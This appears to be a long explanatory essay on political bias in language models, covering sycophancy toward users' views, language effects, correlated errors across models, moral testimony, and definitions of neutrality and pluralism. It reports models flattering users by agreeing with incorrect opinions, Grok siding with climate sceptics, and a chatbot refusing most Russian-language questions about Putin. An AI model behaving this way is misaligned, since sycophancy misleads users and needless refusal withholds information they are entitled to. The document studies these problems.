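
Models don't always move towards conservative users. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), simulated users defended a position in a debate. Models adopted a conservative position 37.0% of the time when a left-wing user defended it, but only 10.8% of the time when a radical-right user did. For progressive positions, the figures were 80.1% and 45.9%. If the radical-right users argued less well, some of the gap reflects their arguments rather than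 their identity.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* offers the clearest comparison of opinions and facts. Its simulated users revealed their views over several messages before asking a question. On abortion, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5% or fewer of its answers to everyone else. In most models, answers about climate change varied much less with the user's views. In the table, a climate score of 10 matches the scientific consensus that warming is serious and humans cause it.

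| Model | Strong climate sceptic | User who strongly accepts the evidence | User who reveals no view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.82 | 9.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.97 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 9.47 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.78 | 8.35 | 9.64 |

Gemma's score leaves out the many times it declined to answer, and it took a position in only slightly more than half of its answers to sceptics. Grok usually told sceptics that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, and in about a quarter of its answers it sided with them outright. Sycophancy explains only part of the drop in Grok's score. The score was lower even with users who accepted the evidence than with users who revealed nothing, so something else about the longer conversation also moved Grok away from the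 consensus.

All six models adapted to users' views about pineapple on pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain why their climate answers stayed steady. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) suggests why models may change their answers less on facts than on opinions. A model changes its answer only when the user's influence is stronger than the model's original tendency to give that answer. Training text contains strong, consistent evidence about climate change, but a model may readily accept a plausible falsehood about a less familiar subject.

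After the abortion questions, the users asked about gun control, which they hadn't mentioned before. Only Grok's answers matched the politics that the users' views on abortion implied. The users had given no opinion on guns for Grok to agree with, so its answers depended purely on the identity it inferred.

A user's politics can also affect which sources a model relies on. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections and gave them the same search results, but changed a short saved note about the user. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media shifted citations to the right and raised citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. xAI's instructions to Grok about distrusting the media may have had a similar effect.

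### Does the language of the question change the answer?

Many people reveal something about themselves through the language they write in. If a model uses the language to guess which country's law applies, its answers can harmlessly differ between languages as long as it names the country. But its answer to whether executions deter murder should be the same in English and Spanish.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, they had the model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They trained a simple classifier on the passages for and against, then used it to score how close each neutral passage came to each side. They call the average score the neutral point.

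Most of the variation in the neutral point (88%) came from differences between prompts within the same language and topic, such as asking for a different genre or focus. The other 12% was systematic. Language accounted for about 7% of all the variation (62% of the systematic part) and the choice of model for between 1% and 2% (12% of the systematic part).

No language leaned towards the same side on every topic. The neutral point can also move because a model argues the two sides differently in another language, even if its neutral passages stay the same. Because the researchers translated the prompts only once, they couldn't fully separate the effect of a language from that of the translation's wording.

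In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French. On the economic scale, where lower numbers are further left, GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 in English and −0.9 in French. GPT-5.2 moved the other way, from −5.7 to −7.4. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, though some of those models had been almost tied.

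The researchers argue that a questionnaire measures the model, the language and the questionnaire together, so its scores aren't comparable across languages. They therefore don't conclude that a model has one ideology in English and another in French. The official translations can't fully explain the shifts between languages, because 12 of the 13 most robust shifts remained when the researchers used new translations. But other changes in wording altered the size of some shifts and reversed a few.

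Other studies differ on how large the effect is. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest left-libertarian lean in English and more centrist or right-leaning answers in languages such as Turkish and Slovenian. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found almost no differences between Western languages. The measurement argument could explain much of this difference, since the studies used different questions and models.

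Some differences between languages don't depend on how a questionnaire is scored. Urman and Makhortykh found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Whatever the cause, these refusals leave people who ask in Russian with less information.

### Can some people know more than others?

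The idea that truth varies between people is different from standpoint theory, though the two are easy to confuse. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory in the 1970s and 1980s, partly from Marx's ideas about class. Standpoint theorists argue that people's social position affects what they can know, and that people with less power often notice things that people with more power miss. For instance, a cleaner has to learn a lot about how an employer's household works, while the employer can get by knowing little about the cleaner's life.

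A prisoner on death row may know things about it that a judge doesn't, and a murder victim's family may know what decades of appeals are like. But what they know is true for everyone. If guards ignore medical emergencies, that is true even if the warden has never noticed. Standpoint theory depends on truth being shared, because one person can see a prison more clearly than another only if there are facts about the prison for both to get right or wrong.

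Most standpoint theorists add that experience alone isn't enough for people to understand their situation, and that they also have to think critically about it, usually together. Critics ask how anyone could tell which social positions give a better view of a subject without already knowing the truth about it. People in the same position also often disagree. A more modest claim is that experience gives people evidence about some questions, and that others can compare this evidence with what they know from elsewhere. This claim avoids both problems.

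A model can take users' experience seriously without changing its facts to suit them. If a former prisoner describes how guards respond to emergencies, the description is evidence about that prison, and it would be just as good if another user passed it on. But a user's political label is not evidence about whether executions deter murder. When Kimi K2.5 moved right for conservatives who had just expressed a left-leaning opinion, it gave more weight to their group than to what they had written.

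## Is a model's agreement evidence that a view is true?

A chatbot's agreement supports a claim only if the chatbot would agree more often when the claim is true than when it is false. This rule comes from Bayes' theorem, which also lies behind the earlier example of the ten studies. As in that example, multiply the odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of agreement if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false

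Suppose a user starts from even odds, and every model they ask agrees with the claim.

| Who agrees | Chance of this if the claim is true | Chance of this if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fairly reliable model | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| One model trained to agree | 99% | 99% | 1 | 50% |
| Five fairly reliable models, working independently | 0.8⁵ = 32.8% | 0.4⁵ = 1.0% | 32 | 97% |
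| Five fairly reliable models that copy one source | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |

If a model was trained to agree with users, its agreement is not evidence for a claim, because it would have given the same answer if the claim were false. If five models copy one source, they will all give the same answer, so the other four add no evidence to the first.

Sycophancy pushes real models towards the second row. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time. Even if they had agreed with every correct opinion, the likelihood ratio for their agreement would be only 1 ÷ 0.637, or 1.57, which would raise the probability that an opinion is correct from 50% to 61%. Users can avoid much of this problem by asking the question without giving their opinion.

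A model with a political lean gives stronger evidence when it agrees with the other side. For example, a left-leaning model that always takes a side on a disputed factual question might give the progressive answer 95% of the time when that answer is true and 85% of the time when it is false. Its agreement with progressives then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or 1.12, which raises a 50% probability to only 53%. The same model gives the conservative answer 15% of the time when that answer is true and 5% of the time when it is false, so its agreement with conservatives has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a 50% probability to 75%. A conservative therefore learns more from this model's agreement than a progressive does, and the reverse would hold for a right-leaning model.

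No chatbot can confirm a whole worldview with a single yes, because a worldview contains many claims, some of them value judgements. Even the factual part is hard to confirm. If a chatbot's agreement raised the probability of each of five independent claims to 67%, the chance that all five were true would be about 13%.

### Do different chatbots make different mistakes?

Someone who gets the same answer from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok may feel that four sources have confirmed it. How strongly their agreement supports the answer depends on how often the models would also agree when they are wrong. Agreement isn't suspicious in itself, because accurate models should agree whenever they are right.

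Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two large sets of answers to multiple-choice exam questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. In the 71-model set, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they matched about 60% of the time. In the 349-model set, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Consulting only the best chatbots therefore doesn't solve the problem of shared errors.

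Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline, and on which models and questions the researchers include.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors:

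effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes.

People expect more from a panel because of the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter does better than chance and makes mistakes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Nine independent voters with these models' accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed, but the nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed. Using only the best model from each family didn't help, since those seven were worth 1.9 independent votes. By Kohli's estimate, panels of people were about twice as independent as the models. But the comparison makes people look more independent than they were, because a mistake that most of them shared would have counted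 as the right answer.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models judge the same claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. They also read judgements directly from the models' activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. This is partly because inaccurate models often make the same mistake by coincidence. Two models that each accept 30% of false claims will both accept 9% of them even if their errors are unrelated.

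Adding many more models doesn't remove the problem either. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number of problems, and models can all fail without agreeing on the same wrong answer. But choosing among the 67 models' answers could not have solved any of those problems.

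Asking one chatbot the same question repeatedly is also a weak check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data in which GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but a model can still repeat the same mistake each time it is asked.

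These experiments mostly used exam questions, reading tasks and simple factual claims. Agreement could be even weaker evidence on contested political claims, because many models lean the same way. In the economics test by Lee and colleagues, for example, 17 of 20 models were more accurate on findings that matched pro-government expectations. Four chatbots that agree on a political claim deserve somewhat more weight than one, but much less than four independent experts. Agreement between a left-leaning model and a right-leaning one is stronger evidence, though both may still have used the same web pages, as Grok and Perplexity's model may have done when they checked posts on X. A user will usually learn more by comparing the chatbots' sources than by asking a fifth chatbot.

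### Taking someone's word on a moral question

For a value judgement, the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio are hard even to specify. If moral realism is right, a model could agree more often with true moral claims than with false ones, but there is no agreed list of moral truths to test it on. If moral claims only express attitudes, there may be no fact beyond those attitudes for the model's agreement to be evidence of.

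People sometimes adopt a moral view because someone they trust holds it, which philosophers call relying on moral testimony. In a case Sliwa discusses, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor takes a friend's word for the answer. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't mind if Eleanor took the friend's word about a train time. Covaci (2019) draws the same contrast between believing a professor about physics and believing a reliable moral expert about capital punishment.

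*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys possible explanations for why relying on moral testimony may be a problem. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Relying on testimony could also damage a person's character, or leave them without moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is wrong. Someone who knows that eating meat is wrong, but not why, may not know what to think about eating oysters or about leather shoes.

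The main argument for moral testimony is that relying on it can reduce the risk of doing wrong. *Moral Deference* argues that people have a duty to minimise this risk, other things being equal, so they may be obliged to defer to an expert who is more likely to be right than they are. A juror deciding on a death sentence, for example, arguably shouldn't risk a prisoner's life just to work out the ethics alone.

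Both sides may be partly right. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that deferring might almost always be the right choice but still worse than reaching the same knowledge without deferring. A philosophy blog post, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), adds that the value of understanding is no reason to ignore reliable testimony. That point seems right, but it assumes that people can tell whose moral testimony is reliable.

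*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because people regard each other as peers on moral questions, about equally likely to be right. On this explanation, deferring to a chatbot would make sense if it were clearly a better moral judge than the user. Showing that it is would be much harder than finding a reliable geographer, whose claims people can check against a map.

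Even a model that perfectly reproduces an expert's moral judgments is only as reliable as that expert. A medical ethicist trained MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate moral expertise, by choosing the right response to a series of cases. It then predicted what that ethicist would advise in new cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, and that medical ethicists disagree about principles as well as cases.

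### Does it matter that models reason well?

Current chatbots are far more capable than MedEthEx, so their opinions might seem to deserve more weight. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover. Across 100 dilemmas, three leading models' lists included 84–89% of what philosophers had listed, which suggests that models can identify most of the relevant considerations. But four much smaller models' lists included 81–86%, so the test barely separates strong models from weak ones.

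Listing considerations also doesn't settle how to weigh them. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty could write identical lists, including wrongful convictions and what murderers deserve, and still disagree about what matters most. Good reasoning helps people see what follows from their values and spot inconsistencies in them, but two people who reason flawlessly from different values may reach opposite conclusions.

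A moral realist might reply that capable reasoners will eventually converge on the moral truth. If so, their agreement on a view would be some evidence that it is true. Language models are a poor test of this idea, because a developer can push a model towards the opposite verdict by swapping the labels in its preference data. Graham and colleagues' left-leaning and right-leaning economics models were almost equally good at maths. Models may also converge because companies train them in similar ways. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that 21 models had similar default preferences on everyday, nonpolitical prompts, while people within each of five countries varied widely.

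### What ratings of moral advice measure

Several experiments have asked people to rate moral advice without telling them who or what wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 US adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. However, the human evaluations came from university undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style.

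Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with a stronger human competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style and had it answer 20 published dilemmas. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 17 ethics scholars and clergy. These raters found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful, and in direct comparisons they chose GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The scholars and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

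In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice. Among people who saw both answers with their sources, 53.2% preferred Appiah's. When the researchers hid the sources, this fell to 46.3%. Knowing the source seems to have changed some preferences even though the advice was the same. *A moral Turing test* likewise found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, whatever the real source.

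Models do worse on messier cases. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) first tested models on 12 standard moral cases, and raters judged every model at least as good as ordinary people. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases with the important details buried among irrelevant ones. On these, raters put three of the six models below ordinary people at identifying what mattered. They also rated professional philosophers no higher than ordinary people. The ratings alone can't show whether the philosophers had no advantage on these cases or had one that the raters couldn't recognise.

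High ratings are evidence that advice is correct only if correct advice gets them more often than incorrect advice does. Nobody has measured this for contested moral questions, because that would require knowing the correct answers. AI advice may well get high ratings whether or not it is correct, since developers train models on human preferences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. They also rated more sycophantic advisers, human or AI, as less manipulative. Final donations to charity didn't differ between the groups.

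### What could give a verdict weight?

A model's moral verdict is most useful when it comes with reasons that a person can check. If a model answers that the death penalty is wrong because courts condemn innocent people, a user can look up exonerations and then decide whether the risk of executing an innocent person matters more than giving murderers what they deserve. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give people moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate, rather than when the listener defers. Once the user has checked the argument, the model's own verdict adds little, because the argument is equally good whoever makes it.

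People may not check the argument behind a model's answer. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people even when it came without an argument. A model can also write a persuasive case for either side, so a user should also ask for the best reply to its argument. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" approach, which says people should weigh an AI's answer alongside their other evidence instead of deferring to it blindly.

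A model's verdict should also stay the same when the question is reworded. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes another study, in which models had a bias toward answering yes or no that people didn't share. One simple test is to ask, in separate conversations, whether the state should be allowed to execute murderers and whether it should be forbidden to. If the model answers yes both times, neither answer should count as evidence.

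Passing this test isn't enough to show that a view is true, because a model trained to follow a party line could pass every time. Gorbett and colleagues found the same limit with factual claims. When two models both accepted a false claim, they also both accepted its opposite in 30–78% of cases, depending on the data. In the remaining cases, at least one model rejected the true opposite, so the two models shared no contradiction that would expose the error.

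Users can better judge what a model's agreement is worth if its developer discloses how it trained the model. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a paper about whether to believe AI systems' reports of their inner states, observes that "no training regime leaves testimony untainted". The same is true of moral verdicts, so no disclosure can show that a model is free of influence. For factual claims, a developer could publish how often the model agrees with true and false claims from each side, which would let users calculate the likelihood ratio. For value judgements, it could at least publish which answers training rewarded. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that it rewards Claude for answers that don't identify it as conservative or liberal. A user who knows this can see that Claude's refusal to take a side on the death penalty is no evidence that the arguments are evenly balanced.

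## Can a model avoid taking a side?

OpenAI's stated goal is that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and Anthropic doesn't want people to be able to tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. Whether a model can meet either goal depends on what neutrality means. People use the word in at least four senses, and a model can be neutral in one sense but slanted in another.

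### Four meanings of neutrality

The most familiar meaning of not taking a side is taking the political midpoint, halfway between the main parties. But the midpoint differs between countries, and even between issues in one country. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties before the September 2026 election. One issue was whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. On a scale from −2 (completely disagree) to 2 (completely agree), three parties were at 2, one was at −1 and four were at −2, including the centre-left Social Democrats. If each party counts equally, the midpoint is −0.375. Grok's texts averaged −0.46 and the other five models' texts averaged +0.83, so Grok was by far the closest to the Swedish midpoint.

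The midpoint also moves over time, as it did on tariffs when many Republicans turned against free trade.

A second meaning is even-handedness, which is equal treatment of mirrored requests. An even-handed model writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty. This works well when both sides have a reasonable case. But suppose one user asks for evidence that US courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and another asks for evidence that they never have. The model can give the first user a list of about 200 exonerations, but it could give the second an equally strong answer only by making things up.

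Neutrality can also mean giving each side space in proportion to the evidence for it. This works well for the two requests about innocent prisoners, but not for value judgements. No study can show how much space the view that murderers deserve to die should get compared with the view that the state must never kill. Allocating space by how many people hold each view would reflect popularity instead of evidence.

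Finally, a model can refuse to answer, but this favours whoever gains from its silence, as when Google's chatbot refused most Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) add in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that refusing to answer could keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

### False balance

A model that aims for the midpoint, or for equal treatment, can easily produce false balance. In the earlier example of ten equally strong studies, three supported a claim and seven counted against it, so the claim had about a 6% chance of being true. If a model gives each side two paragraphs, a reader may conclude that the claim is as likely to be true as false.

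Dividing the space three to seven would be better, but a reader who judges probability by space would still arrive at 30%, five times too high. Stating how strong the overall evidence is would be more reliable. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest giving the support or certainty for each answer along with its content, though they warn that the models of the time were bad at this.

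False balance is harder to define for value judgements. Fisher and colleagues asked models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and decided in advance that a good answer would be direct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. Many people would call that false balance, though a claim about what rights people have is still a value judgement, however widely people accept it. The testers therefore had to decide which value judgements were beyond dispute, and they acknowledge that their choices of desired answers were subjective.

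### Reasonable disagreement

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people in a free society will always disagree about morality and religion, even if they are all reasonable. He called this reasonable pluralism. He thought it arises because the evidence is complicated, important concepts are vague, and people's experiences lead them to weigh things differently. In one sense of neutrality he described, the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is someone's overall view of life and of right and wrong.

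Fisher and colleagues apply this idea to AI developers. The analogy is imperfect because a state can force people to obey it, while a chatbot's users can leave. Developers must also make the difficult decision of what counts as "reasonable", a word Rawls deliberately kept vague.

They give several reasons why full neutrality is impossible:

- The ideal itself favours some values, such as tolerance and civility, over others.
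- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political views too.
- Doing nothing favours the stronger side.
- Nobody can fully check whether a model is neutral, because the effects of its answers are uncertain and its developer's intentions are hidden.
- Training data and human raters are biased, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer on a particular occasion.

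The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a model that isn't neutral between tolerant and intolerant people could still be neutral between two tolerant people who disagree about income tax. The paper partly concedes this in its section on alternative views, which says some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. The third reason is stronger, because it applies to ordinary political disputes and every option a model has affects somebody.

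Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways developers can approximate it.

| Approach | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | The choice of facts can imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers are long and risk false balance |
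| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still persuade people |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same treatment | Answers are less useful for personal decisions |
| Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's politics | Users hear their own views repeated |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known slants | The slants remain |
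| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different slants compete | Users have to compare them |

An answer that avoids taking a side can still be slanted in ways that are easy to miss. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and a model replies that schools currently get 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement of 30%.

The term "reflective neutrality" is misleading, because a model that mirrors the user's views gives each user a one-sided answer. On factual questions, this is sycophancy. Neutrality through diversity requires models with different slants, but most current models lean left and share many of their mistakes.

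### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer who accepts that a model can't be fully neutral can try to make it pluralistic, so that it represents many views instead of none. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways to do this. Suppose 60% of a country's people support the death penalty, and a user there asks whether it is right.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer, such as that murderers deserve death and that the state must never risk killing the innocent. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
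- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer chooses, such as that of a Catholic opponent of executions.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model's answers match the population's, so it supports the death penalty in 60% of conversations and opposes it in 40%.

Overton pluralism suits someone trying to make up their mind, but it depends on how the developer decides what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues consider an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The second condition could count popular falsehoods as reasonable. If a fifth of the population believed that vaccines cause autism, a model might have to present that as one reasonable view. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that a badly defined Overton window can cause false balance, and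 they allow developers to add restrictions. One sensible restriction would be to use popularity only for value judgements and to judge factual claims by the evidence.

Steerable pluralism is useful for writing speeches or understanding opponents. Someone still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label like "Catholic" can turn into a stereotype, as if all Catholics agreed.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to answer individual users. Each user would get one side of the argument, picked at random in proportion to its support. If 10% of people believed that NASA faked the Moon landings, the model would have to give that answer 10% of the time. A company with users all over the world would also have to choose which population its chatbot should match. Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard training on human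 preferences makes models less pluralistic in this sense, but that is a problem only for developers who want distributional pluralism.

A later survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), keeps these three options but recommends that developers state whose judgements define success, such as those of a whole population, one country or a smaller group. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to cover several perspectives by itself, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their answers.

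### What questionnaires miss

Many studies measure political lean with the Political Compass, which gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Its makers haven't published the formula that turns answers into scores.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, checked whether these scores are stable in language models. They gave the test to four small open models, using ten wordings of the instructions. They also fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, four with political content and four without, and ran the test nearly 2,700 times in all. The wording often changed the scores significantly, especially on the economic scale.

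Fine-tuning also changed the models' scores, whether or not the text was political. Across the four models and both scales, scores shifted significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons after training on neutral text and in 24 of 32 after training on political text. Kamal and colleagues point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. A statistically significant shift can be small, and larger models may be more stable. But the result means that a change in a model's score after fine-tuning may not come from the politics of the training data. This effect could account for part of the shift in the experiment with Trump's style, but it can't easily explain the opposite shifts in the economics experiment by Graham and colleagues.

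Questionnaires also force models to take a side. The website Tracking AI, run by Maxim Lott, gives chatbots the Political Compass test every day and tells them to choose from four answers, none of which is neutral. If a chatbot refuses a question ten times, the site scores it on the most recent answer it gave. This makes chatbots easy to compare, but a chatbot that almost always declines to take a side can still get a position on the chart.

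### Asking people from both parties

Another approach is to show people a model's answers and ask which way they lean. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. The Democrats' agreement matters because they had less reason to complain. When the researchers prompted the models for more neutral answers, many of them produced such answers, and more users trusted them.

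These ratings measure how an answer comes across, so they can't distinguish bias from unwelcome facts. People in both parties might rate an answer as left-leaning for saying that humans are warming the planet, because Democrats say it more often. Training a model to remove every perceived slant could make it vaguer about well-established facts.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic measures even-handedness with paired prompts, such as one request to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and another to argue for a Republican one. Its November 2025 test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, analysis and funny stories. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It graded refusals and mentions of opposing views separately.

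In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The comparison wasn't entirely fair to GPT-5, because Anthropic tested it without a system prompt but gave the Claude models one with instructions to be even-handed.

One concern is that Claude was grading Claude. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as the grader instead, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also describes a disagreement about what even-handedness requires. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

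Later Claude models have scored about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from humorous stories with a political point and from requests to persuade the user. The new model also refused 2.1% of political requests, down from 5.1%.

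A high score shows that a model helps both sides about equally when asked. It doesn't show which side the model takes when it isn't asked to argue for one, or whether its claims are true. A model that invented equally good statistics for both sides could score very well. The grader also looks for evidence of similar strength, so it may penalise a model for honestly reporting that one side has little evidence.

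OpenAI's October 2025 test examines more closely how a model responds to loaded questions. It covers 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from angry liberal to angry conservative. One version on immigration includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and another includes "our country is being invaded". The grader checks answers for opinions, one-sided coverage, escalation, dismissal of the user's viewpoint and unjustified refusals.

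OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, on a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased). GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. The test leaves out web search, so it can't detect bias in which sources ChatGPT finds.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in a hundred is political, 0.01% of all answers is 1% of the political ones, and if only one in a thousand is political, it is 10%. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rare slanted questions are.

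### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also use tests like these as rewards in training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method that uses two models as judges. The researchers generate a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. One judge then compares the answer from the model being trained with this pair, on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and gives the highest reward for a 3. The other judge rewards helpful answers and marks down refusals and heavy hedging, so the model can't score well by avoiding the question. After this training, the model was more consistent than every leading model the researchers tested.

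This method defines a good answer as one at the political midpoint. That midpoint depends on the two sample answers, so if the left-leaning one is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, an answer that scores 3 will lean somewhat to the right. On a topic where the evidence favours one side, rewarding the midpoint would also train the model to produce false balance. A developer could avoid this by using the method only for value judgements and open empirical questions, and rewarding accuracy on settled facts.

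### Why do tests of the same company's models disagree?

The Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues is one of the largest tests of how models write about politics. The researchers took most of their 107 proposals from online guides that match voters to parties, and combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. Each combination had neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, which made 148,302 requests across six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the texts on a scale from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers hadn't yet finished checking its classifications against human ones.

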